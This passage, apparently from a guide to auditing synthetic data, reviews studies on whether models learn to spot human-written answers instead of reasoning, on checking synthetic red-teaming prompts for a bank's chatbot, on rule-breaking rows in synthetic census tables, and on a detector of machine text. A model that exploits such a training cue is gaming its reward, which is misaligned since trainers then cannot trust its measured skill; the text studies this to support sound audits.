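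Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, applied a related test to GooseReason-0.7M, a collection of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training models to reason. Each question hides an important part of a passage from a real document and offers the original text alongside plausible but wrong replacements written by a language model. The correct answer is therefore always the only real text among the options. Because training automatically rewards the model for choosing that answer, the model might learn to recognise human writing instead of learning to reason.

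Xin first looked for surface cues. The classifiers received five numbers for each answer: the share of rare words, the variation in word length, the variation in sentence length, the unpredictability of the characters, and how far the mix of nouns, verbs and other word types was from a standard mix. None of these requires understanding the text. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is guessing:

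| | Answers | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 101,926 | 0.584 | 0.598 |
| Science and engineering | 102,414 | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Code | 111,159 | 0.416 | 0.503 |
| All | 315,499 | 0.562 | 0.551 |

The overall AUROC of 0.562 indicates a weak cue. However, the classifiers scored each answer separately, while a model taking the test receives all the options together and might detect that one stands out.

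The result for code led Xin to inspect ten items by hand. In all ten, the wrong answers were copies of the correct code with one small change, such as < instead of >. The dataset's description had not mentioned that the wrong answers for code were made differently. Xin argues that real and synthetic code was nearly identical on the five measures, so the classifier had little to learn from.

That explains a score near 0.5, such as the one from logistic regression, but not 0.416, which is too far below 0.5 to be chance in so large a sample. Such a low score could happen if answers to the same question were split between the training and test portions. For example, suppose one of four almost identical pieces of code is real, and three of the four are in training and one is in the test portion. If the test piece is real, all three in training are synthetic, but if it is synthetic, one of the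 three is real. A classifier that judges by resemblance will therefore rate real code as less likely to be real. Boosted trees can learn such narrow patterns, while logistic regression mostly can't. Xin doesn't report whether answers to the same question stayed in the same portion. An auditor should always keep them together.

Xin then tested whether a model would use the cue. A language model reworded every answer, right or wrong, in a copy of the dataset. For code, it changed only names, comments and layout, since a full rewrite might have repaired the deliberate errors. Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the original dataset and another on the reworded version, each for 60 steps with 1,000 questions per subject.

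Both copies then answered 900 new questions in three versions: with the original answers, with all the answers reworded, and with one original wrong answer put back among the reworded ones. Xin expected a model that relied on the cue to tend to pick the original wrong answer. The gap in the table is the resulting loss of accuracy, calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Original | Reworded | One wrong answer put back | Gap |
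|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on original questions | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Trained on reworded questions | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The model trained on the original questions had the smaller gap, so Xin found no sign that it had learned to use the cue. Its gap was smaller in code and mathematics but larger in science and engineering (0.063 against 0.050). The paper's text reverses the science and engineering result.

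This is weak evidence that the cue is harmless. With four options, guessing would score 25%, and both models scored below that on the reworded questions. In mathematics, they scored 10% to 17%. Models that had barely learned the task may not have learned its shortcuts either. The two gaps differ by about five questions out of 900, or 0.6 percentage points. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.7 percentage points. Xin acknowledges that the training was short and that each model was trained only once.

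The test may also push the result in the wrong direction, because the wrong answer that Xin put back was synthetic, like every wrong answer in the dataset. A model that had learned to avoid the generator's style would reject it, which would shrink the gap. A model that prefers human writing would be more likely to choose a wrong answer taken from real human text.

An auditor should test separately whether a cue exists and whether models use it. A classifier can detect a cue, but only an experiment that changes the cue can show whether models use it. The bank could shorten its synthetic prompts without changing what they request, then attack the chatbot again. If the same prompts succeed, the difference in length may not matter for this test, even though it makes the prompts easy to recognise.

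### Other models and second attempts

Any model that wrote, filtered or judged the prompts may have an advantage or disadvantage on them. The bank should run the real and synthetic prompts on several models that had no part in the process, and compare the results model by model. As with benchmarks, the two sets can give the same average across models but rank the models in reverse order, and a developer who relied on the synthetic set might then choose the least safe model. The bank should also replace the judge and have people check a sample of its decisions from each set, since a judge could make more mistakes on one set than the other.

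The last step applies to prompts that were included because they had worked. They will usually succeed less often when rerun, for the reasons given in the retest calculation for red-teaming prompts. The bank should run each one several more times on every model and report only the new results. This includes the model used to select the prompts, because its original failures were the reason for choosing them.

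### Working without real data

Organisations with no real data, perhaps because their product is new, can still list target statistics, examine rejected items, look for duplicates, run an answer-only test and repeat the scoring with other models. These checks can expose faults but can't show that the set resembles real data. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of AI tutoring, makes this point about simulated students. Profiles, histories and behavioural data constrain a simulation in different ways, but only a comparison with real learners shows how it still differs from them.

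Logical rules are among the most useful checks because they need no real records. Arthur and Schwartz (2026), in *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data*, show how much a standard audit can miss without them. They used an image generator, not a language model, to produce three synthetic versions of a US census table, each with the columns arranged differently. They scored 5,000 rows from each version with SDMetrics, a common tool that compares single columns and pairs with real data, then checked every row against simple rules.

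| Arrangement of columns | SDMetrics score | Rows that break a rule | F1 score for predicting high incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 82% | 70% | 0.06 |
| Correlated columns together | 87% | 14% | 0.25 |
| Columns with related meanings together | 84% | 12% | 0.16 |

In the first version, 59% of the rows had a negative value for capital gains or losses, which the table doesn't allow. An average over many columns can hide such an error. In a 15-column table, a score of zero in one column lowers the average by less than 7 points.

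The other two versions had no negative values, but they still contained female husbands and male wives. In the third version, 7.6% of rows were female husbands and 3.8% were male wives. If real data contain almost no such rows, the total variation distance for the combination of sex and family role is at least 0.11. A tool that scores a pair of columns as 1 minus this distance could still give this pair up to 0.89, even though about one row in nine is impossible.

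The third version broke the fewest rules, but classifiers trained on the second were better at identifying people with high incomes. Their F1 score was still poor, at 0.25. The second version probably did better partly because 22% of its rows had high incomes, compared with 15% in the third version and 24% in the real data. Passing the rules is therefore a minimum requirement, and makers who know the rules can fix those errors without improving anything else.

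For a red-teaming set, the rules might be that every prompt contains a request, that the request matches its harm category, and that no prompt mentions the expected answer. When real records become available, the auditor should check them against the same rules, because real data contain mistakes and unusual cases too.

Auditors can use a detector of machine-written text to check whether the supposedly real comparison data contain synthetic text. Prompts collected from the internet today may well have been written with a chatbot's help. The detector can't replace real data, however, and it needs its own sample that is free of synthetic text.

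*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for whole collections of text. It measures vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It then calculates how far these measures are from their usual values in text written before language models were common. Users don't need to know which model might have produced the synthetic text, but they do need enough older text of the same kind, which may be unavailable for a new product or for confidential company documents.

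The alarm threshold also needs careful calibration. Myakala and colleagues first set it from 15 clean documents, aiming for false alarms on 5% of clean texts, but the actual rate on encyclopaedic, legal and clinical text was 21%. Aiming for 1% hardly helped, because even if the threshold is the highest of 15 clean scores, a new clean document has a one in 16 chance (about 6%) of exceeding it. The actual rate was probably higher than that because the same 15 documents had also defined what counted as usual. With 100 separate documents for calibration, the false-alarm rate was between 4% and 7% in every field, including news, where the first threshold had produced no false alarms.

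Most of the clean text in this test came from templates, so real legal or clinical documents might give different results. The evidence that SynthSentry detects synthetic text is also limited. In one experiment, its combined score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, but vocabulary variety alone did slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.93). The synthetic text was deliberately repetitive, which made it easy to find. In another experiment, the generators were very small models, and each comparison used only 12 clean and 12 generated documents.

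Myakala and colleagues also note that someone who knows the three measures could write synthetic text that passes them. They add that the detector might wrongly flag people who write in a second language, because their vocabulary may be less varied. The experiments did not include such writers.

Using the detector as a filter can also remove documents worth keeping. Myakala and colleagues mixed synthetic text with documents that contained eight invented facts, removed the pieces of text with the highest scores, and trained a small model on the rest. With up to 60% of the pieces removed, the model still learned the facts as well as it did from the full mixture. At 75%, the filter had removed nearly all the synthetic text and had begun to delete the documents with the facts. In one version of the experiment, the model then remembered six facts instead of all eight.
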